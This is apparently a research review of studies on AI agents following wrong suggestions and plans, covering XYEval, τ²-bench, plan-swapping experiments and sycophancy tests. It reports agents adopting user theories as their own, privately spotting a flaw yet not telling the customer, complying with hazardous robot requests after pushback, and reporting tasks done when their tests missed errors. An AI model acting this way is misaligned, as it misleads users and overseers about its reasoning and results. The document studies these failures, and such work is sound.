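
### Equal starting scores on Terminal-Bench

Four models solved between 67.4% and 68.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks unaided, but lost between 9.1% and 46.7% of their scores when given a wrong suggestion. This seems to be strong evidence that something other than skill determines how much a wrong suggestion misleads a model.

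However, each Gemini model received suggestions it had written itself, while Opus and GPT-5.5 received suggestions written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. A more capable model may write more convincing suggestions, and a model may find its own reasoning especially convincing. The large drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore partly reflect its skill at writing misleading suggestions.

The published percentages make it possible to work out how many tasks each model lost and gained:

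| Model | Writer of the suggestions | Solved without suggestion | Of these, failed with it | Newly solved with it | Share of solved tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | itself | 60 of 89 | 30 | 2 | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | itself | 61 of 89 | 25 | 4 | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | itself | 60 of 89 | 15 | 3 | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55 of 81 | 14 | 9 | 25.5% |
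| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62 of 81 | 17 | 2 | 27.4% |

The paper lists 89 tasks for every model, but the scores for Opus and GPT-5.5 fit only 81.

Gemini 3.5 Flash and Opus make a cleaner comparison because both received suggestions written by the same model, Flash. They started level, and Flash then lost a net 21 tasks while Opus lost 5, a difference of about 17 percentage points as a share of all tasks. A rough calculation that treats the two models' results as independent gives a standard error of 8 points, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The two models' conditions also differed, since only Flash was given its own writing, and it ran on a medium reasoning setting while Opus ran on the maximum.

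Counting only tasks that each model had solved before narrows the gap to 41.0% for Flash against 25.5% for Opus. Wu and colleagues regard this as the purer measure, but it is subject to regression to the mean. In two runs under identical conditions, a model should gain about as many tasks as it loses. Opus lost 14 tasks and gained nine, which suggests that chance accounts for a good part of its losses. Chance explains much less of the result for Flash, which lost 25 and gained four.

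Neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 received suggestions it had written itself, and both ran on very high reasoning settings. GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than Opus without suggestions but fewer with them, for a net loss of 15 tasks compared with Opus's 5. However, both models lost nearly the same share of the tasks they had solved before. Almost all of the difference in net losses comes from nine tasks that Opus solved only when given suggestions, and interpreting those nine would require a repeat run without suggestions.

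### A different order on software bugs

The models that resisted wrong suggestions best on Terminal-Bench did not resist them best on SWE-bench Verified. There, Opus lost 16.1% and GPT-5.5 lost 20.5%, while the three Gemini models lost between 9.2% and 10.9%. This suggests that a model's readiness to follow suggestions is not general across tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the suggestions for all five models, so differences between the models that generate suggestions cannot explain the result.

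Opus lost 14.5 percentage points, twice as much as Flash (7.2). The statistical evidence for this difference is about as strong as the evidence for the opposite difference on Terminal-Bench. Flash again received suggestions it had written itself, and this time it had the smallest overall drop, which counts against the idea that models find their own suggestions especially convincing. Opus's maximum reasoning setting evidently did not protect it from the wrong suggestions.

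Opus and GPT-5.5 attempted only 200 of the 500 bugs, and a different selection might have given different drops. All five models ran in Google's internal harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, whereas Terminal-Bench used a public one called Terminus-2. An internal harness may suit Google's own models better. But the researchers checked that their settings produced baseline scores close to those the developers had published, and there is no sign that the harness held Opus back, since its baseline was 90.0%. The comparison between models also depends on the measure used. Opus lost 17.8% of the tasks it had solved before, barely more than the 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5.5 lost 28.6%.

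The best-matched comparison in XYEval is between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on SWE-bench Pro. Both ran on the same 731 tasks in the same harness, with suggestions from the same generator. Without the wrong suggestion, each solved 53.8% of the tasks. With it, Gemini Pro solved 37.2% and Gemini Flash 42.8%. Gemini Pro lost 35.9% of the tasks it had solved before and Gemini Flash lost 25.7%, even though Gemini Pro used the higher reasoning setting. With this many tasks, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

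But the same two models barely differed on SWE-bench Verified, and on τ²-bench the order reversed, with Flash dropping 37.2% and Pro 25.9%. The tendency to follow wrong suggestions therefore seems to depend on the kind of task and suggestion more than on a single trait. XYEval also includes no right suggestions, so the results cannot show whether Pro and Flash differ in how well they tell right suggestions from wrong ones or in how readily they accept any suggestion.

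### How agents went wrong

Wu and colleagues used a language model to mark where each agent agreed or disagreed with the suggestion in its transcript. Agreement occurred mostly in failed runs and disagreement mostly in successful ones. Agents that failed usually accepted the suggestion very early. Those that succeeded either rejected it at once or used their tools to gather evidence against it during the run. The suggestions hardly changed the average length of a run, so misled agents do not seem to have spent long discovering their mistake.

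The judge also sorted the cases of agreement by type. The most common was "lack of reasoning", in which an agent accepts the suggestion as fact without evaluating it. In one example, an agent wrote that the description "correctly points out" the source of a bug. This type made up 53.5% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 66.7% for Opus, 78.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 84.8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 89.3% for GPT-5.5. In fewer cases, agents voiced doubts but still complied (19.0% for Opus and 2.1% for GPT-5.5).

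Most of the time, then, agents did not knowingly defer to the user. But the label describes only what an agent wrote, so we can't tell from it whether the agent was unable to see the flaw or never looked for it.

Agents also adopted suggestions as their own ideas. When a user blamed a bug in the data library xarray on a method called `stack`, Gemini 3.5 Flash described the same theory as its "gut feeling". To measure this, the researchers extracted statements in which an agent claimed or credited an idea, and counted those that presented the wrong suggestion as the agent's own. The rate more than doubled in both models they examined when the suggestion was present. It was above zero even without the suggestion, since models sometimes arrive at the same wrong idea unaided and the judge makes mistakes. An agent that mistakes a user's theory for its own has less reason to think it needs checking.

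On τ²-bench, the agents' private reasoning identified a flaw or a relevant company policy in 92.1% of conversations on average. In 23.0% to 33.8% of these, depending on the Gemini model, the agent never told the customer. Inability to see the problem cannot explain why these agents stayed silent, so their silence is better evidence for disposition than the unreasoned agreement found in most cases. However, an agent may notice a policy without realising that a suggestion won't help.

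### Customers who insist

In the standard version of τ²-bench, the simulated customer drops the suggestion as soon as the agent objects. Wu and colleagues also tested a customer who drops it only after a full explanation. In one of these conversations, an airline passenger demanded compensation for a completed flight, and the agent correctly replied that the policy forbade it. The passenger asked, "Are you calling me a liar?" and demanded a supervisor, and the agent transferred the call.

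The customer's insistence added little to the drops in performance, although the researchers conclude that agents struggle to defend their reasoning under pressure. The drop grew most for Gemini 3.1 Pro on airline tasks, from 47.6% to 52.4%, a difference of two tasks out of 50. With an insistent customer, Gemini 3.7 Flash did no worse on the same tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better on retail ones. Agents also kept silent about a flaw less often when the customer insisted, in 14.5% to 26.2% of cases, perhaps because they had more chances to speak.

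A standing instruction to expect insistence had a larger effect. On airline tasks, it cut the drop to 28.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 15.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. But the instruction listed invalid cancellations and unnecessary transfers as demands to resist, and the six false beliefs in the test included ones about cancelling and transferring. The agents may have done better partly because they knew what to look out for.

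### Two kinds of warning

The researchers tried two more general-purpose instructions on four of the benchmarks. The first warned that users may ask for something that does not address their real problem, and told agents to evaluate all suggestions critically. The second quoted the wrong suggestion and told the agent to ignore it, which no real developer could do but which shows how much a warning could achieve at best. The table gives the relative drops for two of the models:

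| Benchmark | Model | No warning | General warning | Exact warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 18.3% | 3.3% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4% | 16.4% | 3.3% |
| τ²-bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% | 15.0% | 0.6% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.2% | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.9% | 11.1% | 1.3% rise |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.2% | 6.7% | 0.8% |
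| HLE | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 4.3% rise | 11.7% rise |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11.6% | 2.6% | 14.3% rise |

On Terminal-Bench, the general warning removed more than half the drop in score for both models, and all of it for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The warning contained no information about any particular task, so these agents must already have been able to avoid many of the failures. This is XYEval's best evidence that they lost points because they readily followed wrong suggestions rather than because they lacked skill.

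However, all the suggestions in this test were wrong, so ignoring every one would have worked just as well, and the evidence does not show that the agents' judgement improved. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested a similar instruction with users who were sometimes right. They told seven models to change an answer only if re-examining the question or checkable evidence supported the change. The instruction mainly changed how readily the models conceded, and only one model got better at telling when the user was right.

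The general warning barely helped on SWE-bench Verified, where the exact warning removed nearly all of the drop. Perhaps these agents could not tell which claims were wrong, even when looking for errors. The wrong diagnosis also replaced the reporter's own and read as part of the bug report, so an agent may not have realised the warning applied to it. On HLE, the exact warning lifted scores well above the baseline, probably because it helps to know that one line of thought is wrong.

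Warnings have had a similar partial effect outside XYEval. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two open models answered questions accompanied by a made-up web excerpt, in which either a professor or the writer's dog recommended an answer. A one-sentence warning that the excerpt was untrusted made both models follow the recommendation less. On average, though, each model still chose the recommended answer more often than without the excerpt, even when the dog recommended it.

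### Advice that is wrong by accident

Ordinary mistakes may do roughly as much damage as XYEval's suggestions, which are designed to mislead and come from a generator with access to the solution. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) gave repair agents the output of fault localisation tools, which list the parts of a program most likely to contain a bug. They tested three models with three tools each on SWE-bench Verified. When a tool's list included no correct location, the share of bugs the agents fixed fell by between 0.8 and 12.3 percentage points, with a median of 5.6. The Gemini models in XYEval lost 7 to 8 points on the same benchmark. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the lists don't include reasons for their choices.

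Agents given a wrong list of places to look usually started there, but they differed in how well they recovered. The clearest case involved Java bugs for which a tool called SoapFL suggested files. When every suggested file was wrong, all three models still began with one of them in about 98% or 99% of runs. DeepSeek-v4 Flash later reached a correct file in 94.7% of those runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 89.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in only 48.8%. Gemini was also the weakest of the three at fixing such bugs unaided, so skill probably explains much of the gap.

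Looking at the suggested file first is a sensible way to test a suggestion, but staying there is risky. Shi and colleagues read 40 runs with wrong lists. In 23 of them, the agent made its main edit in the suggested code, and nine of these fixes passed the tests. In the other 17, it made its main edit elsewhere, and 13 passed. Correct advice helped GPT-5.6 Luna, which fixed 80.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified when given the right location and the cause of each bug, compared with 73.4% unaided.

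Agents can also follow a person's mistaken theory. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), agents diagnosed 12 real faults in software for self-driving heavy vehicles. In one case, the person reporting the fault blamed speed control, and the basic agent repeated this theory in all three of its explanations, although it could have checked the theory against the vehicle's data. A separate agent that had not seen the theory found the correct cause. But in another case, the reporter's theory led to an explanation that both of the study's experts rated highly and that no other agent produced.

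*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) tested an agent designed to treat a user's theory as one hypothesis among several. In two of ten cases, the agent still chose the wrong cause that the user had suggested.

### Newer models

The models in XYEval now have successors, and the evidence on those comes from related tests. Of the seven models Basta and colleagues tested, only the two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna distinguished well between users who were right and users who were wrong. However, the questions differed between the two groups of users, as in the study by Hussain and Nielbo.

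In a second experiment, the same seven models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only after the system had verified the customer. Five never broke this rule, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers in the first experiment. The system showed the agent whether verification had succeeded, so the right decision was much easier to check than a theory about a bug.

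Newer models also differ in how they respond to insistence. *SayDo* (2026) asked models to carry out tasks with hidden hazards, some by controlling a robot step by step. In the robot tests, Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original instruction in only 2 of 220 episodes, but complied in 54 more after the user pushed back against its refusal. The GPT models did not comply in any of 1,131 episodes with pushback. Across all models, when users pushed back, the model complied in 10% of chat episodes and 22% of robot episodes, usually at the user's first reassurance. A hazardous request differs from a wrong plan, so these figures do not predict how either family would handle a mistaken diagnosis.

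An agent that checks a suggestion may still fail to notice that it is wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked coding agents, including one built on GPT-6 Astra, whether finished code was correct. The agents were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. When writing code themselves, agents reported a task as done once their own tests passed, even if those tests missed a mistake. An agent makes the same error if it tries the Django form, sees a clean username and stops. When told only that verification had failed, agents repaired between a tenth and a third of the mistakes they had missed, compared with between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed.

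## What models take from a whole plan

Each wrong suggestion in XYEval pointed to one cause, file or change. A full plan contains many choices, and a model can carry out some and drop the rest. It can also follow a plan faithfully and get a worse result, either because its own approach would have been better or because it lacks the skill to carry the plan out.

### Two models exchange plans

In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) had AI agents write programs that predict how machines wear out or fail. They used 24 public datasets on equipment such as bearings, batteries and jet engines. An agent receives data from some machines and has two hours to write a program, which the researchers then test on data from other machines. The score is the percentage by which the program's error is lower than a simple baseline's. A score of 50 means the program has half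 the baseline's error, and a program that doesn't run scores 0.

A separate session of GPT-6 Astra then wrote up each finished method as a plan of about 500 words. The plan contained no code but included every choice the agent had made, including settings it had found by trial and error. The researchers gave the plan to a second agent without naming the author, and told it to depart from the plan only where the plan conflicted with the task. They swapped plans between Astra, the strongest of the four large models they tested, and GPT-6 Luna, the weakest.

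With Astra's plans, Luna's average score rose from 31.0 to 36.8. On the 18 datasets where Astra had been the better modeller, Luna gained 12.2 points. On the six where Astra had been worse, Luna lost 13.3. Every dataset counts equally, so the average change is:

(18 × 12.2 − 6 × 13.3) / 24 = 5.8 points

If Luna had followed Astra's plans on the 18 datasets and worked alone on the other six, it would have gained about 9.2 points. This is a best case because it relies on choosing the datasets with hindsight. Luna lost more than a third of that possible gain by following the weaker plans.

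With Luna's plans, Astra's score fell even further, from 44.2 to 31.5, almost exactly Luna's own score. After the researchers excluded test splits where both agents scored at the very top or bottom of the scale, 44 remained. On 16 of these, Astra's program made the same predictions as Luna's, although Astra had written new code without seeing Luna's. Astra also finished in a median of 12 minutes instead of 42, presumably because it skipped most of the experimenting that normally gives it an advantage.

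Astra's results suffered when it received a weaker plan, despite its greater skill. This is not evidence that Astra is especially inclined to follow plans, because its instructions were to implement the plan it received. The experiment shows that once an agent follows a plan, the plan determines most of the result.

### Agents that follow their own plans

Following any plan might lower an agent's score, for instance because a short text leaves out details. To check this, Chen and colleagues had Astra carry out simplified versions of its own plans that left out neural networks and combinations of several models. They also had both agents write plans before seeing any data, using only the task description, the machine's documentation and the file layout. Both agents then carried out these early plans with full access to the data.

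| Plan | Score when Luna carries it out | Score when Astra carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 31.0 | 44.2 |
| Astra's, based on its finished method | 36.8 | 42.6 (simplified) |
| Luna's, based on its finished method | not tested | 31.5 |
| Astra's, from before it saw the data | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| Luna's, from before it saw the data | 26.0 | 28.0 |

Astra lost only 1.6 points with its own simplified plans, so its fall to 31.5 came from the content of Luna's plans, not from following a plan. Luna was not tested with plans based on its own finished methods.

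The early plans hurt both agents, whoever had written them. Astra lost 14.7 points by carrying out its own early plans, so a plan can harm an agent even when the agent isn't deferring to anyone else. An agent that commits to a plan too soon gives up what it would have learned along the way. Astra's early plans had little effect on Luna's results when the researchers offered them as advice instead of instructions.

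Some plans also carried a flaw that neither agent could have found by testing. In a dataset on air-handling units, the people who collected the data had introduced faults in every unit on the same schedule, so the date and time alone predicted a fault. Most of the large models found and used this pattern, and other agents picked it up from their plans. Programs that relied on the schedule scored well on the unseen units because those units shared it. When the researchers shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less.

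### Plans that are too hard to carry out

A good plan can also be too demanding for the agent that receives it. Qwen3.6, a model small enough to run on one workstation, delivered a working program in 57% of runs without a plan, 53% with Luna's plans and 32% with Astra's. Its average score was 12.6 without a plan and 9.3 with Astra's plans. That difference could be chance, since two runs of the same Qwen setup differed by as much as 7.5 points, but the fall in working programs is harder to attribute to chance. When Qwen did finish one of Astra's designs, the result was about as good as its own work on the same data.

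Chen and colleagues summarise this with a formula:

expected score = Φ((θ − c) / σ) × Q

Here θ is the agent's capability, c is how demanding the plan is, σ is the spread of the two, and Q is the score the plan earns if the agent completes it. The function Φ, from the standard bell curve, turns the gap between capability and demand into a probability of completing the plan. For example, a plan worth 60 points that an agent completes 30% of the time has an expected score of 18, while a plan worth 40 points that it completes 80% of the time has an expected score of 32. The agent should therefore choose the second plan, even though it is worth fewer points.

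The formula also explains why a stronger model can gain less from checking its ability than from checking the plan. Astra could complete nearly anything Luna proposed, so Astra's score depended almost entirely on Q.

### Wrong strategy and wrong numbers

A plan for a calculation contains both a strategy and specific numbers, and either can be wrong. St Sauver (2026), in *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, tested them separately on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Most language models write one piece of text after another. A diffusion model starts with every position blank and fills them in over many passes, and it can see the plan from the first pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a plan of about 100 tokens (short pieces of text) for each of 1,319 school maths problems, and St Sauver then altered the plans in several ways:

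| What LLaDA received | Accuracy (%) | Change from no plan | Change from the sound plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong strategy | 59.3 | −16.3 | −27.6 |
| Plan for a different problem | 71.0 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Right strategy, wrong numbers | 74.5 | −1.1 | −12.4 |
| No plan | 75.6 | n/a | −11.3 |
| Random tokens | 78.2 | +2.6 | −8.7 |
| Sound plan, shuffled | 80.0 | +4.4 | −6.9 |
| Sound plan | 86.9 | +11.3 | n/a |

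When a plan had the right strategy but wrong numbers, LLaDA lost all the benefit it got from a sound plan. It scored 1.1 points lower than with no plan at all, compared with 16.3 points lower when the strategy was wrong. St Sauver concludes from these figures that the model follows a plan's strategy but is robust to its numbers. If LLaDA had kept the strategy and worked out the numbers itself, though, it should have kept most of the benefit.

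St Sauver also found that plans giving only a strategy, with no numbers, raised accuracy to 85.7%, which supports this reading. Leaving the numbers out was therefore much better than getting them wrong. A wrong strategy still did the most damage, perhaps because the problem states the correct numbers, which the model can compare with the plan's, but not the correct method.

LLaDA seems to have had little ability to reject a bad plan. In the first pass, it gave every kind of plan more than its share of attention, including plans with a wrong strategy and even random tokens. Attention measures how strongly the model draws on each part of the text. St Sauver also sorted 169 wrong answers that LLaDA gave when it had sound or nearly sound plans from Sonnet. In 59.2% the plan was right but the model made a mistake in carrying it out, in 16.0% the plan misled the model, and in none did the model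 ignore the plan.

Whether following a plan improved accuracy depended on which model wrote the plan. Plans by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy by 11.6 points in the main experiment, and plans by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it by 6.7 points. Plans by Llama 3.1 8B lowered it by 1.6 points, and plans by Llama 3.2 3B lowered it by 6.8 points. LLaDA's own plans made no significant difference. These results come from one small model, and St Sauver ran the test of altered plans only once. They may not apply to agents that can check a plan with tools.

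### Plans with a missing step

Coding agents often receive the same general plan for every bug: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which four models worked on bugs with the standard plan, no plan, or one of six variations. The variations left out reproduction, left out validation, added a run of the project's existing tests, added a final summary, moved the patch ahead of reproduction, or repeated the standard plan every five steps.

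They scored how closely each run matched its plan on three measures:

coverage = planned steps performed / planned steps

order = planned steps in the right relative order / planned steps

fidelity = planned steps / (planned steps + kinds of unplanned step performed)

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

The order score counts only the first time an agent performs each step. An agent that performs all four steps but writes the test before looking at the code scores 1, 3/4 and 1, for a compliance of 0.91. An agent that reads the code, patches it and stops scores 1/2, 1/2 and 1, for a compliance of 0.63.

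The four models followed the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small performed the steps in order but added others of its own. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but left out steps or changed their order, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied significantly more in runs that fixed the bug than in runs that didn't, but the other two models did not.

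A model's behaviour can match a plan without the plan having caused it. With no plan, Devstral-small still worked through most of the standard steps, so a high compliance score partly reflects habits from training. Altered plans are more informative. When Liu and colleagues changed the plan to put patching before reproducing the bug, DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to patching, as instructed, but Devstral-small kept reproducing the bug first, which suggests that habit can outweigh a plan.

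All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already worked in a way similar to the plan. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, even though they had followed the plan less closely. A plan can apparently help a model that carries out only parts of it.

Liu and colleagues found that models did worse with a plan that was missing a step than with no plan. One reason is that models seem to treat a missing step as one they should not take, even if they would normally take it. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only reproduction. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it normally uses that step to catch and correct bad patches. DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation anyway, did only slightly worse.

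The evidence for this is weaker for DeepSeek-R1, which had the largest drops. It produced malformed commands on 349 of the 497 bugs with the plan that left out reproduction, and on 413 with the plan that only added a summary at the end. Most of its failures are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the plan. Unlike the wrong diagnoses in XYEval, the incomplete plans also omit something useful without sending the agent in the wrong direction.

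Even the standard plan was sometimes the wrong one. Across the four models, there were 96 cases in which a model fixed a bug without the plan but failed with it. Only 31 remained when the researchers kept just the bugs on which a model's results had been the same in three standard runs, so chance probably explains many of the others. The researchers read the remaining cases and found that the plan's required test to reproduce the bug was often faulty, and the models that had written it kept trying to pass it. Without the plan, they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

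### Adopting a strategy without the judgement behind it

A model may also follow a plan without understanding what its steps are for. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) asked agents to measure a material's thermal properties by heating a sample and fitting a simulator to the temperatures. In some tasks the simulator lacked part of the real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample, so its best fit gave wrong values. The agents had to report each property as a range that they were 95% sure contained the true value. In these tasks, GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the true value 94% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5's only 62%.

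The researchers then described Astra's strategy to three Claude 5.5 models. If the simulator appeared inadequate, the models should look for conditions in which it was still accurate, confirm that it fitted those data, and base their answers on them. The hint gave weaker heating, shorter experiments and better-placed sensors as examples. Because the researchers had written it after studying Astra's runs on the same tasks, they repeated the test on new ones, with these results:

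| Model | Runs with a low-power experiment | Answers based on one dataset | Typical error | Change in share of ranges containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% → 93% | 39% → 89% | 13% → 6% | +1 point |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% → 99% | 53% → 85% | 13% → 7% | 0 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% → 82% | 20% → 49% | 14% → 10% | +4 points |

The models adopted the strategy, and their estimates improved. But the models also reported narrower ranges, so the true values still fell outside those ranges about as often as before.

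The hint worked best where one simple action was enough. On the original tasks where the material's conductivity changed with temperature, gentle heating largely solved the problem, and the share of Opus's ranges that contained the true value rose from 73% to 98%. With a glued joint, where an agent has to work out which part of the sample the simulator describes correctly, the share rose only from 77% to 80%. On tasks with heat radiation, the models heated the sample gently but did not also shorten the experiment, although the hint mentioned both.

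Opus was capable of better judgement, since its ranges contained the true value 97% of the time on a very high reasoning setting without any hint. A different hint, which told the models to widen their ranges to allow for errors in the simulator, made no detectable difference at the default setting. The models readily followed the hint that gave a concrete action, but not the one that gave a general caution. Weston and colleagues did not test a wrong strategy, so we don't know whether the models would have adopted one as easily.

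### Executors that depart from a sound plan

Models can also fail because they lose track of a good plan. When Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs. The reminders kept them from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders. This suggests that some of their earlier failures came from not following the plan closely enough.

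Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, counted such departures in two kinds of puzzle game. A planner chose each sub-goal, such as moving a box to a certain square, and an executor chose the moves. In 31.1% of failed runs, the executor did something other than pursue its sub-goal. In 85.0%, the planner and executor disagreed at least once about what was on the board. Only 8.4% involved weak planning or execution. A run can count towards more than one of these categories.

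The 31.1% figure may include cases where the executor was right to abandon its sub-goal, because an AI judge decided only whether the executor had pursued the sub-goal, not whether it was a good one. The figure also leaves out successful runs, where departing from the plan may have helped.

Some executors that seem to ignore a plan are trying to follow it. In one puzzle, the correct moves were right and then up. The executor misread a box's position as one column too far right, pushed right twice and got the box stuck. The sub-goal was sound and the executor pursued it, but the planner and executor had read the board differently. Of the runs in which the executor pursued every sub-goal, 82.9% contained at least one such disagreement about the board.

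Li and colleagues also tested what executors do when a sub-goal is impossible. GPT-5.6-sol returned control to the planner in its first reply only 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 94.5% when the researchers added relevant facts about the board, supplied by Claude Opus 5, but stayed at 0.4% when they added irrelevant text of the same length. Because the model usually rejected impossible sub-goals once it had the facts, its earlier compliance looks more like a failure to detect the obstacle than a general tendency to follow the plan. But the executor already had access to the board, and the added facts also showed it where to look, so it may have missed the obstacle only because it did not check.

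## Whether more skilled models resist wrong plans better

An executor that accepts sub-goals without checking them might keep doing so however good it becomes at the task. The case for disposition rests on a short argument along these lines:

1. Models differ widely in how often they adopt wrong plans.
2. A model's baseline score does not predict how often it adopts them.
3. Therefore, something other than skill sets the adoption rate.

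The four models that started with similar scores on Terminal-Bench but lost very different shares of them seem to fit this argument. Testing it properly requires more models, but most of the larger comparisons use a wrong answer, a misleading chart, a false caption or an outdated note instead of a plan. Their results apply to plans only if models respond to plans in a similar way.

### How widely models differ

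The widest spread between models comes from *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, by Camassa and Shiller (2026). They told 13 models to answer every question in a fixed way, for instance with "USA". They then inserted up to 50 fake earlier replies in which the model answered "EU" instead. Averaged over different numbers of fake replies, Llama 3.3 70B obeyed the instruction 99% of the time and Qwen3 235B 1%. Hermes-4 70B, the same size as the Llama model, obeyed it 2% of the time.

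Repeating one word is an odd request, and models differed less when the instruction called for real work. When told to translate into Russian despite planted translations into French, or given similar conflicts, they obeyed the instruction between 4% and 70% of the time. Obedience also depended on what the instruction told the model to say. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed 87% of the time when the fixed answer was true or expressed a liking for being helpful, and 6% when it was false or expressed the opposite. Obeying was correct in this test, so a model that holds firmly to instructions would do well, but the same habit could lead it to follow a wrong plan.

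Models differ much less when they can easily check what they receive. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight models 200 questions with extended reasoning switched off. After the first reply, a scripted user pushed a particular answer or opinion three times. The researchers counted how often the model endorsed it at the end, leaving out conversations in which it had done so from the start:

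| What the user pushed | How the model could check it | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a factual question | Recall one fact | 1.3% |
| Wrong answer to an easy puzzle question | Find one clue that rules it out | 6.4% |
| Wrong answer to a hard puzzle question | Combine 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Exact value for an unknowable quantity | No check possible | 8.0% |
| One side of a disputed policy | No check possible | 13.1% |
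| A personal choice | No check possible | 77.0% |

All the models had endorsement rates close to zero on facts, but their rates varied widely on questions that could not be checked. Grok-4.3 endorsed the pushed policy in 0.4% of conversations, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 51.4%. Endorsement of personal choices ranged from 38.6% for Grok-4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Yang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to see what best explained adoption. Removing the type of question lowered the model's fit, measured by McFadden's R², by 0.485. Removing the identity of the language model lowered it by 0.139, and removing the style of pressure by only 0.009. The first premise is therefore true of some tasks and nearly false of others. Most plans probably fall in between, because an agent can check them but the check takes work, though the wrong Django diagnosis was easy to check.

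### Comparisons that find little link with skill

The most direct evidence for the second premise comes from *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, by Li, Han and colleagues (2026). They gave 13 models 140 office-style tasks that required opening a dashboard, reading a chart and submitting a decision. Each task had two versions that differed only in whether the chart was clean or misleading. In one task, the agent had to find a city's largest source of water. Surface water supplied 41.2% and groundwater 29.8%, but the misleading chart exaggerated groundwater's share.

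An agent's accuracy with clean charts had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the share of those successes it kept when the charts were misleading. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved 83.6% of the tasks with clean charts, but with misleading charts GPT-5.5 failed 59.0% of the tasks it had solved, compared with 41.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest accuracy with clean charts (60.7%) and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest (87.1%), but Haiku lost a smaller share of its successes (43.5%) than Opus did (48.4%).

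Some of these losses were probably due to chance, because the researchers selected tasks on the basis of a single success and report no second run with clean charts. But in 616 of the 689 losses, the agent took the action that the misleading chart favoured, which suggests that the charts caused most of them. The correlation is imprecise because it covers only 13 models. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.60 to 0.50, so there could still be a moderate link in either direction.

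A chart also differs from a plan because it supplies evidence, not advice. Accuracy on clean charts doesn't measure the ability to spot distorted ones. When Li and colleagues warned six of the models about misleading charts, accuracy on the misleading versions rose only from 40.8% to 45.6%. The warning should have helped more if the models could see the distortions but trusted the charts anyway. The near-zero correlation may therefore reflect that reading charts and spotting distortions are separate skills, with disposition playing a smaller part.

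*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) came closer to supplying a plan. Six models worked with a GPT-5 advisor that had the best solution and suggested what to do at each step. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best of several sale listings while avoiding scams, or choose the one code change out of four that fixed a security flaw. When the researchers told the advisor to mislead the models, scores fell by an average of 40.6 percentage points.

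Each model did each kind of task, which gives 18 pairs of scores. The correlation between unaided scores and scores with bad advice was 0.28 (p = 0.25), with a 95% interval of about −0.21 to 0.66. Robinson and colleagues take this as a sign that skill and resistance are largely separate. But the models' average unaided scores ranged only from 67.2% to 74.4%, and such small differences in skill make any link with resistance harder to detect. The test also had only four website tasks and ten of each other kind. A single average per model would hide large differences between kinds of task, since Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on websites and 10 on code.

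Other results in the same study are better evidence for disposition than the correlation is. The researchers asked the models to rate each suggested action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal). Bad suggestions averaged −0.47 and good ones 0.54, so the models could evidently tell them apart much of the time, though they may still have misjudged the ones they followed. Asking for a rating may also prompt a check that a model would otherwise skip. In a separate test, the researchers told the models that advice could be helpful or manipulative. Scores rose by 18.1 points with bad advice and fell by 15.6 with good advice, which looks more like greater reluctance to accept any advice than a better ability to tell good from bad.

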